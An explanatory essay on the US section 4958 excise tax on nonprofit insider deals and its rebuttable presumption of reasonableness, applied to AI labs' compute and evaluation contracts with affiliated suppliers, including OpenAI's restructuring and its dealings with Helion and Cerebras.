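# The rebuttable presumption of reasonableness and AI labs' contracts with affiliated suppliers

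## The US tax on nonprofit insider deals and the procedure that protects against it

Section 4958 of the US Internal Revenue Code taxes insiders who take more value out of a nonprofit than they give it. Under Treasury Department regulations, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must presume that a deal was fair if people with no stake in it approved it beforehand, relied on evidence of what others pay, and recorded their reasons in time. Tax lawyers call this the rebuttable presumption of reasonableness. It stands until an opponent produces enough evidence against it.

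AI labs also buy from companies tied to their owners, executives and directors. The same procedure might keep those deals honest, depending on whether the tax applies to a given lab, whether the steps would work on such contracts if a lab adopted them, and whether a fair price is the right test.

Suppose a nonprofit lab rents chips from a company in which the lab's chief executive holds 40% of the voting shares. The lab pays $110 million for a year's use of chips that it could have rented elsewhere for $100 million. Everyone involved may have acted in good faith, and the executive may believe this supplier is the best one. But the lab has still given $10 million, for nothing in return, to a company that its chief executive partly owns.

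The rental agreement is a compute contract, which is a contract to buy or rent computing capacity for training or running AI models. The chip company is an affiliated supplier, meaning a provider that invests in the lab, has the lab's executives or directors among its owners, or shares a controller with it. Labs also sign evaluation contracts, under which another organisation tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims, paid or unpaid. Some labs are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Section 4958 does not cover such a company itself, but it can apply to the company's payments if a nonprofit controls the company.

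### Why Congress chose a tax on the insider

A nonprofit may make a surplus but may not hand it to the people who run it. Charities exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and social welfare organisations exempt under section 501(c)(4), qualify only if none of their net earnings go to a private shareholder or individual. Lawyers call a breach "private inurement". The public gives up tax revenue on the understanding that the money will serve the organisation's purpose, and a nonprofit has no shareholders to complain when an executive takes too much.

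Before 1996, the only sanction the code specifically authorised for a charity's inurement was revoking its exemption, according to the IRS's *Excise Taxes* (2024), a technical guide to section 4958. A Congressional Research Service analysis in Tax Notes (1995) explained that the IRS seldom wanted to do this because revocation could hurt the people the charity served and did not penalise the insiders who had gained. In the chip case, the lab would lose its exemption as well as the $10 million, and the supplier would keep the money. Congressional committees had proposed a partial remedy in their 1994 health care bills, with penalty taxes limited to tax-exempt health care organisations.

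Congress passed the general version two years later as part of the Taxpayer Bill of Rights 2, a law mostly about how the IRS treats ordinary taxpayers. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (1996) lists the insider taxes under "Revenue Offsets". Heck's *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 2*, a 1996 article on the new law, put them at $33 million of the $196 million the law was to raise. The House passed the bill by 425 votes to 0, as Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 985* records, and President Clinton signed it on July 30, 1996. The taxes apply to deals made on or after September 14, 1995, except under written contracts that were already binding the day before.

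Practitioners call these taxes "intermediate sanctions" because they fall between doing nothing and revoking the exemption. Revocation remains possible, but in its report the House committee expected the IRS to use the taxes alone unless the excess was serious enough to cast doubt on whether the organisation still functioned as a charity. In its first proposed regulations, *Failure by Certain Charitable Organizations to Meet Certain Qualification Requirements* (1998), the IRS said that in deciding whether to revoke an exemption it would weigh factors including repeated violations, the size of the excess, compliance with other laws, and whether the organisation had put safeguards in place afterwards.

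### Which deals and which people the tax covers

An excess benefit transaction is a deal in which a nonprofit gives an insider more value than it receives in return. The tax rates apply to the difference, called the excess benefit, not to the whole price. For property and the right to use property, value means fair market value, the price on which a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree, with neither under compulsion and both reasonably well informed. For services, value means what similar enterprises would ordinarily pay for similar work in similar circumstances. Those enterprises may be taxable companies, so a nonprofit lab can compare itself with commercial labs.

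The tax depends on the value exchanged, so an insider who overcharges the nonprofit owes it even if the overcharge was an honest mistake. An insider with a conflict of interest who sells at a fair price owes nothing, even if the approval process was a sham. The tax still applies if the nonprofit routes the payment through a subsidiary it controls or a go-between that has agreed to pass the benefit on.

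"Disqualified person" is the tax law's term for an insider, meaning someone able to exercise substantial influence over the nonprofit, as well as certain relatives and companies they control. Influence at any time in the five years before the deal is enough, so an executive who resigns a month before signing still counts. Voting board members count automatically, and so, in practice, do chief executives and finance chiefs. For other people, the IRS guide lists facts that suggest influence, such as having founded the organisation, given it large sums, or held authority over a substantial share of its capital spending. The relatives include spouses, siblings, ancestors and descendants down to great-grandchildren. A corporation is a disqualified person if other disqualified persons together hold more than 35% of its voting power.

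In the chip case, the executive's 40% stake puts the supplier over that last threshold, so the supplier is itself a disqualified person and an overpayment to it is an excess benefit transaction. If the executive held 20% and no other insider owned shares, the lab would lose the same $10 million, but the IRS would have a harder case. It would need to show that the supplier had substantial influence over the lab in some other way, or that the lab was using the supplier to pass a benefit to the executive.

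The tax also has an exception for first contracts, which covers fixed payments to a recipient who was not yet an insider when the parties signed. A payment is fixed if the contract sets the amount, or a formula that yields it, and leaves neither side discretion over it. A chip company that signs first and gains influence over the lab later therefore owes no tax on fixed payments under the original contract, provided it substantially performs. The protection ends when the two sides renew the contract or change the price by more than an incidental amount. It also ends on the earliest date on which the lab could have terminated the contract without the supplier's consent and without a substantial penalty.

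### Who pays, worked for an excess of $10 million

These taxes fall on the insider who received the excess and, to a much smaller degree, on the managers who let it happen, but not on the nonprofit. Counsel Stack's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions*, a copy of the statute updated through Public Law 119-99, still lists initial rates of 25% for the insider and 10% for managers.

| Payment | Who pays | On a $10 million excess |
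|---|---|---|
| First tax: 25% of the excess | The insider who received it | $2.5 million |
| Correction: the excess itself plus interest, paid back to the nonprofit | The same insider | $10 million plus interest |
| Second tax: 200% of the excess, if the insider does not correct in time | The same insider | $20 million if the insider repays nothing |
| Managers' tax: 10% of the excess, up to a cap | Managers who knowingly approved | $20,000 in total |

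Correction means putting the nonprofit back where it would have been had the insider dealt with it under the highest fiduciary standards. In practice the insider pays in cash, since a promissory note doesn't count, and adds interest from the date of the deal, compounded yearly at no less than a published federal rate. At an assumed 4% over two years, correcting the $10 million would take about $10.8 million, and with the first tax the total would be $13.3 million. An insider who pays back only part owes the 200% tax on the rest, so leaving $4 million unpaid would add $8 million in tax.

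The correction period runs until the IRS mails a notice of deficiency for the first tax or assesses that tax, whichever comes first. The insider learns of the examination well before then. Even after the period ends, according to the IRS's temporary regulations, *Excise Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* (2001), the IRS will not collect the 200% tax if the insider corrects within 90 days after it mails the notice. So the 200% tax applies only to someone who refuses to return the money after being caught. For everyone else the penalty is 25%, and the IRS can waive even that if the insider corrects in time and shows reasonable cause.

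The 25% tax is a weak deterrent on its own unless somebody is checking for insider deals. Suppose a wholly cynical insider keeps $10 million if nobody notices, and otherwise returns it with interest and pays a $2.5 million tax. If the interest is a fair charge for the use of the money, and we ignore reputation, state law and any extra penalties for flagrant cases, the insider comes out ahead on average unless the chance of being caught is at least 80%. Few insiders reason this way, however, and a public finding of self-enrichment may hurt them more than the tax.

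In the chip case, the company that received the overpayment owes the insider's taxes. If the IRS finds that the chief executive also received the excess, the two are jointly and severally liable, so the IRS can collect the whole sum from either. If the lab reimbursed the executive, the IRS would count the reimbursement as a further benefit when judging whether the executive's total pay was reasonable. The parties can keep a compute contract that overcharges the lab for several years, but they may need to reprice it because the payments made in each tax year can form a new excess benefit transaction.

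Organisation managers (officers, directors, trustees and people with similar powers) owe the 10% tax only if they took part in the deal knowingly, wilfully and without reasonable cause. "Knowing" requires actual knowledge of the relevant facts. The amount they can owe is limited mainly by a cap, which is now $20,000 per transaction according to the IRS's public guidance page, *Intermediate sanctions*. The final regulations of 2002 give $10,000, as does *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, a copy of the regulation on the university MSSU's planned-giving site. Congress has since doubled the figure, but as of the 2024 guide the Treasury had not updated its regulations for amendments Congress made in 2006 and later.

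The tax on managers is 10% of the excess benefit, capped at $20,000, so it stops growing once the excess reaches $200,000. On a $10 million excess, the managers together owe 0.2%, or $4,000 each if five directors split it equally. That is very little compared with the size of a compute contract, and a board that took its section 4958 risk seriously would do so for reasons other than money.

### Where the presumption came from

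The presumption comes from Treasury regulations, not from section 4958 itself. The House Ways and Means Committee wrote in House Report 104-506 of March 28, 1996, which accompanied the bill, that the parties to a deal should be able to rely on a presumption of reasonableness. It told the Treasury and the IRS to issue guidance that included one. The Treasury could therefore narrow or extend the presumption by rulemaking, without a new vote in Congress.

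The regulations took almost six years. The IRS asked for comments in 1996 and received 28 letters, many of them about the presumption. Several writers wanted boards to be able to approve general guidelines instead of individual deals. The proposed regulations of August 4, 1998 came close to granting this by letting a board authorise other people to approve deals on its behalf if they followed procedures the board had set. Other writers wanted an assurance that the IRS would not hold it against an organisation if it skipped the procedure, and the proposed regulations gave that assurance.

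After a hearing in March 1999, the Treasury and the IRS issued temporary regulations on January 10, 2001, that added a protection for managers. A manager who relied on the fact that the board had met the conditions for the presumption would ordinarily not count as having "knowingly" approved an excess benefit. Commenters asked for more protection, and the final regulations of January 23, 2002, published as the IRS's *Excise Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* (2002), dropped the reliance requirement. A director is now protected if the body that approved the deal met the conditions, even if that director never reviewed the file.

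The final rule is also narrower than the 1998 proposal, which extended the presumption to property, the right to use property, and "any other benefit or privilege". The final text, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), covers only payments under a compensation arrangement and transfers of property or of the right to use it. A plain chip rental fits the phrase "right to use property" reasonably well. A cloud service that bundles chips with software, storage and engineers fits less clearly, and a lab might have to defend part of the price as payment for services. The drafters evidently had salaries in mind, since all five of their worked examples on comparable prices are about pay, at a university, a hospital and a repertory theatre.

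### The three requirements and what they buy

An authorised body must approve the deal in advance, and none of its members may have a conflict of interest in that deal. The body can be the nonprofit's board, a committee of the board or a delegate acting under the board's procedures. Before deciding, it must obtain and rely on appropriate comparability data, meaning evidence of what similar parties pay for similar goods or services. It must also document the basis for its decision at the time.

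Even if a nonprofit does all this, the IRS can still overcome the presumption, but only with enough contrary evidence to undercut the comparability data the body relied on. If the payment is fixed, the IRS can use only facts that existed when the parties signed, unless one of them substantially fails to perform. If the lab in the chip case had agreed to a fixed rent at the market rate and that rate had then halved, the IRS could not use the later rate against it.

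Using the procedure is optional. In 1998 the IRS chose not to propose a rule requiring every covered nonprofit to follow the three steps, which it described as the "more burdensome alternative". It estimated that the record-keeping would take an organisation about six hours a year on average, and as many as 308 in some cases. Under the 2001 regulations, failure to gather the material "in no way implies" that the price was unreasonable. If a nonprofit skips the steps, the IRS judges the deal on its facts and circumstances, according to its guidance page *Rebuttable presumption*.

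A nonprofit cannot get the IRS to confirm in advance that it has met the requirements for the presumption, because the agency does not issue private rulings on that question. The board has to judge its own compliance, and it learns whether the IRS agrees only if the IRS examines the deal.

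## Which AI organisations the rule already covers

Among the largest AI developers, only OpenAI has a charity above it that could make section 4958 apply. The charity buys very little itself, and the for-profit business pays for computing capacity. The tax therefore reaches OpenAI's compute contracts only if the charity controls the business. The tax regulation defines control by ownership, regardless of who directs the business. By that definition, the charity has probably controlled the business only since October 2025, although it has formally been in charge throughout.

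### The coverage test

A payment falls under section 4958 if it meets three conditions:

1. The payer is a covered nonprofit. That means a 501(c)(3) charity, a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation, or one of a small class of nonprofit health insurers. Private foundations and government bodies fall outside.
2. The recipient is a disqualified person.
3. The value reached that person directly, through an entity the nonprofit controls, or through a go-between.

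The statute also covers an organisation that qualified at any time in the previous five years, so a nonprofit cannot avoid meeting the first condition by giving up its exemption just before a deal. The same five-year look-back applies to insiders.

The second condition is the hard one for suppliers to meet. eCFR's *Definition of disqualified person*, the government's online copy of the regulation as of August 2026, lists facts that suggest influence, and a supplier's importance to the nonprofit is not among them. In one example, a company runs a charity's bingo games, keeps a share of the takings and brings in more than half of the charity's income. The company is an insider because it manages the games and its pay comes from them. A cloud provider that only rents chips to a lab neither manages the lab's activities nor takes a share of their revenue, even if the lab would have to close without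 it. The list is not exhaustive, so the IRS could still argue from all the facts that such a provider has substantial influence.

The 35% rule also counts only insiders' votes in the supplier, so a supplier's large stake in a company beneath the nonprofit does not trigger it. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after the 2025 restructuring, and even a 40% stake would not have automatically made it a disqualified person.

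### OpenAI before the October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit met the first condition. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders set it up as a 501(c)(3) organisation because they thought a public charity would serve the mission best. Its directors and its chief executive, Sam Altman, were insiders.

But the nonprofit had few deals to tax. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows total spending of $7.8 million, including $7.6 million in grants and nothing for information technology. Any compute contract worth examining belonged to the companies beneath it.

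The nonprofit governed those companies through a wholly owned entity, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the managing partner of three businesses taxed as partnerships. A managing partner can run a business while owning almost none of it, but under the section 4958 regulation, a nonprofit controls a partnership only if it owns more than 50% of the profits interests or the capital interests.

It is arguable whether OpenAI's nonprofit owned that much. On the return, it described a "small investment interest" in the companies and a right to all profits left over after investors and employees had received their capped payouts. The leftover could have been most of the money if the companies had earned far more than the caps, but it might have been nothing if they had closed in 2024. The nonprofit's allocated share of income that year was zero. The regulation has no formula for valuing this kind of right.

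OpenAI answered "No" on its return when asked whether it had a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13), a provision about income from subsidiaries that uses the same thresholds of more than 50% as section 4958. It gave the same answer for each of the nine related corporations it listed. Elsewhere on the return, it wrote that it protected its exemption by "maintaining control of the for-profit subsidiaries". Both statements can be true, because a nonprofit can have authority over a company without owning more than half of it. But if OpenAI's "No" was right, an insider who overcharged one of those companies for computing capacity would ordinarily have owed nothing under section 4958.

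The exception would have been a deal in which the company served as a go-between. The nonprofit must first have given the company value. The IRS must then show either that there was an understanding that the company would pass the benefit to an insider, or that the company had no significant purpose of its own in doing so. A business that buys chips with its investors' money to train models would rarely meet these conditions.

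### Whether the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group

On October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation continues to control the company and now holds conventional equity in it. *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's announcement of the restructuring, also describes the Foundation as controlling the business. Both use "control" in its everyday sense, and a company's description of itself doesn't settle its tax position.

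The change from partnership to corporation matters more. For a stock corporation, the regulation defines control as "ownership (by vote or value) of more than 50 percent of the stock". Either measure is enough, but the Foundation does not meet the test by value because it holds only about 26% of the equity.

The OpenAI Foundation probably passes a control test based on voting power. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, who belong to a coalition of nonprofits critical of the restructuring, describe a special share of "Class N" stock that gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. Because this share is separate from the Foundation's common stock, the Foundation could sell all of its common stock and still choose the directors.

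The section 4958 regulation has no method for counting votes when one class of stock elects the board and the others do not. The Treasury has a method for a different tax, on private foundations that own businesses. Under that method, a class's share of the votes equals the share of directors it can elect. If a class elects three of eight directors, it has 37.5% of the votes, and a foundation owning a fifth of that class has 7.5%. The count is the same even if other shareholders must approve extraordinary steps such as changes to the charter. The sole holder of a class that elects nearly every director would therefore have nearly all the votes.

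On balance, OpenAI Group looks like a controlled entity, though neither the IRS nor a court appears to have ruled on this structure. An insider contesting the tax could argue that the Treasury wrote this method for another purpose, which has some merit. The insider could also argue that holding a single share with a special power is not what people ordinarily mean by owning most of a company's stock. That argument is weaker, because the words "by vote or value" would be odd if voting power could never count without a matching economic stake. The Foundation's power also comes from stock, whereas the old nonprofit's came from its position as managing partner.

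The Foundation's other powers and the concessions won by state attorneys general may affect how OpenAI behaves, but they add nothing to this argument because none of them is ownership of stock. Aguilar and Bracy report that the Foundation has sole authority over the company's safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), another critical assessment, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before agreeing not to object. Not For Private Gain considers the most important to be the requirement that the company's directors put the mission ahead of shareholders when they make safety and security decisions.

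The definition may also miss some of the subsidiaries through which OpenAI Group can sign contracts. The regulation uses section 318 of the tax code to decide whether the Foundation indirectly owns a subsidiary. Section 318 treats a shareholder as owning what a corporation owns only if the shareholder has at least half of that corporation's stock by value, and the Foundation has 26% of OpenAI Group's. Read literally, the definition would cover OpenAI Group but not a corporation that OpenAI Group wholly owns. It would still cover a subsidiary that is a single-owner limited liability company of the kind that tax law generally treats as part of its parent. For other subsidiaries, the IRS would have to rely on the go-between rule.

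If OpenAI Group is a controlled entity, any overpayment it makes to a disqualified person counts as an overpayment by the Foundation. The presumption also becomes easier to use, because the body that approves a deal may belong either to the nonprofit or to an entity it controls (Code of Federal Regulations, *Rebuttable presumption that a transaction is not an excess benefit transaction*, 2019). OpenAI Group's own board or committee could therefore approve a contract under the procedure, if none of the members involved had a conflict of interest.

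The recipient must still be an insider of the Foundation, but people who run OpenAI Group may qualify even if they hold no post at the Foundation. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity puts its only hospital into a jointly owned company, and an outside firm manages the hospital. That firm is an insider of the charity because the stake in the company is the charity's main asset and the hospital's work is the basis of the charity's tax exemption. The Foundation's main asset is likewise its stake in OpenAI Group, although the Foundation also makes grants, so the comparison is close but not exact.

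### The Foundation's tax status, and what section 4941 would change

All this assumes that the Foundation is a public charity, which it is, despite its name. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a UCLA law school paper, explains why it still qualifies after the restructuring. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) also describes it as legally a public charity, and therefore exempt from the requirement that most large foundations pay out 5% of their assets each year.

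The main way for a charity to keep that status is to show that it gets enough of its support from the public, normally at least a third over five years. OpenAI reported 86.75% for 2020 to 2024, but the sums involved are tiny for an organisation with about $130 billion in assets. Public support was $7.7 million out of total support of $8.9 million, and nearly all the rest was investment income.

If the Foundation had received another $14.2 million in dividends or interest over those five years, and no more donations, its public support would have fallen to one third of its total support. That $14.2 million is about 0.01% of the value of its OpenAI stake. The Foundation could sell shares without hurting the ratio, because the gains don't count towards total support, but interest on the proceeds would count. At an assumed 4%, $1 billion in the bank would earn $40 million a year. One rich donor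 could not restore the ratio, because a private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of total support. The Foundation would have other ways to qualify, including a test that accepts 10% public support if other facts are favourable, but it may have to work to keep a status it now holds easily.

If it lost that status, section 4958 would no longer apply. Private foundations have their own rules on self-dealing in section 4941 (Levitt 2009, *Excess Benefit Transactions Under Section 4958 And Revocation Of Tax-Exempt Status*). Those rules forbid most transactions between a foundation and its insiders, whatever the price. The IRS pointed to this contrast in 2002, when a commenter wanted nonprofits to be able to demand back the specific property they had transferred to an insider. Section 4941 requires the parties to undo a deal where possible because the deal itself was forbidden.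 The IRS refused to copy that rule into section 4958, which allows deals with insiders and taxes only the excess.

In the chip case, where the lab paid $110 million for capacity worth $100 million, the first tax under section 4958 is $2.5 million. Under section 4941, it is 10% of the whole amount involved for each year or part of a year until the parties correct the deal, which comes to at least $11 million. If the lab had paid exactly $100 million, section 4958 would impose no tax, but section 4941 would still impose $10 million. Section 4941 has exceptions, for example for property lent free of charge and for reasonable pay for certain personal services, but an ordinary chip rental fits neither. Following the three-step procedure would not prevent the section 4941 tax, which applies even when the price is fair.

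If the Foundation were a private foundation, the 50% question would also matter less. The self-dealing rules cover some deals made by companies that a foundation controls, and they define control as the power to make the company enter the deal. A private foundation and its insiders also face a limit on business holdings, generally 20% of a company's voting stock. The Foundation could hardly keep its current hold on OpenAI Group under that limit, so it has a strong reason to remain a public charity.

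### Labs outside the rule, and nonprofit evaluators inside it

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, SpaceX's AI division is part of a for-profit company, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. They fail the first condition, so the tax could apply to them only through a nonprofit parent. Aguilar and Bracy note that Google and Anthropic have no charitable shareholder controlling their boards. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects directors, a power similar to the OpenAI Foundation's. But a trust would bring the company under section 4958 only if the trust were exempt under section 501(c)(3) or 501(c)(4). If an executive's chip company overcharges one of these labs, the executive may face other legal trouble but owes no excess-benefit tax.

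By contrast, the tax covers a nonprofit evaluator's dealings with its own insiders if the evaluator is a public charity, however small it is compared with the labs it tests. Such an evaluator is in the same position as the lab in the chip case if it rents chips from a company 40% owned by one of its directors.

A lab can also be the evaluator's insider. One of the listed facts that suggest influence over a charity is having given a large share of its donations in the current year or the previous four. If a lab has given an evaluator that much and the IRS concludes that the lab has substantial influence, the lab may receive an excess benefit when the evaluator tests the lab's models for less than the work is worth. The lab could answer that it gave the evaluator something else of value in return, such as access to its models. It could also point out that its gift exceeded the discount. In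 the IRS's view, no excess benefit arises in connection with a gift worth more than what the donor receives in return.

Whether a covered nonprofit's payment to an evaluator can be an excess benefit depends partly on the evaluator's tax status. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 in 2024 to the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that the nonprofit's return lists as a 501(c)(3). The regulation deems 501(c)(3) organisations to have no substantial influence over another nonprofit, so a grant like this cannot be an excess benefit to the recipient. A for-profit evaluator has no such automatic protection, but if it only gives professional advice for a customary fee and makes no decisions, that is evidence that it is not an insider. A speaker at the IRS's public hearing objected that such advisers can have a great deal of influence. The IRS kept the factor but noted that it could still treat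 an adviser as an insider if the facts warranted it.

### A supplier that signs and invests on the same day

A payment that meets all three conditions may still fall outside the rule under the exception for first contracts, however unfair the price. The exception applies only if the supplier was not a disqualified person "immediately prior to entering into the contract".

The IRS adopted the exception in response to a 1999 appeals court decision about the United Cancer Council, a charity that had signed a very one-sided contract with a fundraising company. The Seventh Circuit concluded that a contract negotiated at arm's length with a stranger could not amount to private inurement, even if the stranger had the stronger bargaining position and the contract gave it control of the charity. A commenter later urged the IRS to drop the exception and to judge insider status when the money is paid.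 The IRS declined, reasoning that it was enough protection to reassess the arrangement whenever the parties materially change the contract or the insider fails to perform.

Suppose a cloud company with no earlier tie to a nonprofit lab signs a five-year compute contract, buys 30% of the lab's for-profit subsidiary, and obtains the right to name two directors of the nonprofit, all on the same day. Suppose also that this right gives it substantial influence. If all the documents take effect together, the company was not an insider immediately beforehand, so the fixed payments it receives under the contract are outside the tax for as long as the exception lasts. In a closely parallel example in the regulation, a management company becomes an insider of a hospital by signing its contract, and the IRS still treats that contract as a first contract.

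If the investment closes before the compute contract is signed, the supplier is an insider when it signs the contract, and the tax applies to the whole contract, even though the commercial bargain would be the same in the reverse order. A rule that depends on the order of signing is easy to avoid. It is also most lenient where the price is least reliable, since a lab may agree to overpay for chips to get an investment on good terms. If the tax applies, the IRS must consider everything that the supplier exchanged with the nonprofit and the entities it controls, so a generous investment could offset an expensive chip rental.

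Changing the order in which contracts are signed doesn't help a supplier that is already a disqualified person. In another of the regulation's examples, a hospital's new chief operating officer hires a billing company in which the officer holds more than 35% of the votes. The officer's employment contract is a first contract, but the billing contract is not, because the company had already become a disqualified person when the officer did.

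The payments must also be fixed. A price per chip-hour multiplied by metered hours probably qualifies because, although the lab decides how many hours to use, nobody has discretion in calculating the bill. A clause letting the supplier charge whatever its list price is at the time would not qualify. A clause passing on electricity and other costs that the supplier can influence probably would not qualify either, since the IRS treats the management company's reimbursed expenses as outside the exception even though its main fee is inside. To judge those extra payments, the IRS looks at all the payments made, including the fixed part.

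Adding capacity later may also end the exception, since it changes the amounts the lab must pay. The exception continues if the supplier extends the term using an option that the original contract lets it exercise alone, but if the lab extends the term using its own option, that creates a new contract that the IRS can examine.

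## How AI labs deal with suppliers tied to their owners and executives

When a lab overpays an affiliated supplier, the supplier's owners gain and the lab's owners lose, and some of the same people may be on both sides. An executive of the lab may own part of the supplier, as in the chip case, the supplier may have bought shares in the lab, or one person may control both companies.

How much someone gains from an overcharge depends on how much of each company they own. The sums below assume a $10 million overcharge, ignore tax, and treat each dollar of profit as adding a dollar to a company's value.

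| Who | Share of the supplier | Share of the lab | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive with no shares in the lab | 40% | 0% | $4.0 million |
| Supplier that has invested in the lab | 100% | 27% | $7.3 million |
| Founder who controls both | 40% | 15% | $2.5 million |

Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, so it would bear $2.7 million of such an overcharge and keep the rest. Investing in a customer therefore only slightly reduces the incentive to overcharge it. A founder who owns shares in both the lab and its supplier gains when the price favours the company in which the founder has the larger stake. If the founder's two percentages were swapped, the overcharge would cost the founder $2.5 million, and the supplier's other shareholders would have to worry about the lab paying too little for its chips.

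### Altman, Helion and OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds no direct equity in OpenAI. He owns shares in hundreds of startups, some of which do business with OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he confirmed in court an indirect interest in OpenAI through the startup investor Y Combinator. If OpenAI overpaid one of his startups, Altman would gain as its shareholder and probably lose very little through OpenAI.

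Helion hopes to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. Altman has been a shareholder since 2014 and invested $375 million in 2021. Most public information about Helion's dealings with OpenAI comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of April 2026, which Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarises.

Helion was behind on its technical commitments and running low on cash when Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it, half of a planned $1 billion round. The proposed price valued Helion at about $35 billion, over six times its previous valuation. Altman also asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI.

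OpenAI declined to invest in Helion, and Altman took no part in the formal decision. Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some stayed out of an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages could become evidence in a lawsuit.

At a $35 billion valuation, the proposed $500 million investment would have bought OpenAI about 1.4% of Helion. Proctor (2026) reported in *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy* that Helion raised $465 million in June 2026 at a $15.5 billion valuation. At that valuation, the same stake would have been worth about $221 million, which suggests OpenAI would have overpaid by roughly $279 million. The overpayment may have been even larger, because the June investors who accepted that valuation included Thrive Capital, a firm close to Altman that has also invested in OpenAI.

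Altman's gain could have been much larger than OpenAI's loss. A new funding round sets a price for all of a company's existing shares, so a sixfold rise in Helion's valuation would have multiplied the paper value of Altman's stake even if Helion had spent all $500 million on reactors. The excess benefit that section 4958 taxes does not include an insider's paper gain on shares they already own.

OpenAI did sign a different agreement with Helion, which gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035. That is the output of about 25 Hoover Dams, according to Business Today. A right to buy doesn't oblige OpenAI to buy anything, so the agreement may have cost it very little. But it was valuable to Helion, which cited the contract in talks with prospective investors.

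A test based on price works poorly for a deal like OpenAI's with Helion. OpenAI might never pay Helion anything, and if it does, the price might be fair. Helion received a famous customer's endorsement at the outset, which is hard to value because few comparable sales exist.

It is hard to judge whether the endorsement was sensible, because Helion's product doesn't exist yet. In September 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging on when it expected to sell fusion electricity. But the US government plans to invest $175 million in Helion, according to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. This is some evidence that people outside Altman's circle take the technology seriously, though Stenlund notes that Helion's backers also include people with ties to President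 Trump.

Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together, but he kept a large holding. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese-language account of later American reporting, values that holding at $4.1 billion or more after the June round. If that figure is right, Altman owns about 26% of Helion. If voting power is roughly proportional to the value of holdings, the 35% rule would not cover Helion unless other OpenAI insiders held about another 9%.

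### Cerebras and the executives who own its shares

In the winter of 2025–26, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips. The deal was first reported at $10 billion. By the time Cerebras filed to go public in April 2026, the figure was $20 billion, about 39 times its revenue the year before. When Cerebras had tried to go public earlier, investors worried that too much of its revenue came from Abu Dhabi. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) suggests that the contracts with OpenAI and Amazon resolved that worry. Cerebras went public in May at a value of almost $95 billion. Its early shareholders therefore had a great deal to gain from the OpenAI contract.

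Several of those shareholders were OpenAI insiders. A Sacramento Bee story on ArcaMax names four people whom Cerebras lists as investors: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its director Adam D'Angelo, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who has since left. The size of their holdings is unclear, but nothing suggests they total more than 35% of the votes.

Brockman gave the most direct evidence when he testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026), Brockman said he had owned shares in Cerebras at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company. He also has a stake in Helion.

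Brockman's incentives are more mixed than Altman's. His OpenAI stake is worth close to $30 billion, or about 3.5% of the company at the $850 billion valuation reported in April. If he owns less than 3.5% of Cerebras, an overcharge by Cerebras would cost him more through OpenAI than it earned him through Cerebras. But that holds only if a dollar of profit adds a dollar to a company's value, and investors may have valued a new $20 billion customer at far more than the profit on its orders.

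Brockman is also tied to Altman's other investments. In 2017 Altman gave him a share, then worth $10 million, of Altman's family office, the firm that manages the family's money. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, warned in an email that this might give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam." Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he wouldn't put it quite like that. An executive with a share of a colleague's portfolio can profit from a startup without being listed as one of its shareholders.

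OpenAI itself also stands to gain from Cerebras's success. As far as outsiders know, that isn't true of the Helion power agreement. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion and can acquire up to about 10% of the company, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) report on the filing. The loan agreement gave it access to a sixth of that stake, and about another sixth depends on Cerebras maintaining a value of $40 billion. At the price in May, the full 10% was worth about $9.5 billion, before anything OpenAI has to pay for the shares. If OpenAI's purchases make Cerebras more valuable, OpenAI may get part of that value back.

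Those shares also give OpenAI and its executives a common interest in Cerebras's share price. In the autumn, OpenAI chose Nvidia chips over Cerebras's for a fast version of one of its models, and Cerebras shares fell 20% in a week, according to 杨's *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*. Altman then wrote publicly that Cerebras was a "close partner". On the next trading day the shares rose by as much as 9.5%, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026). The choice of Nvidia counts partly in OpenAI's favour, because its own insiders owned Cerebras shares. The episode also shows that a brief public statement by a customer's chief executive can add substantially to the value of a supplier's shares.

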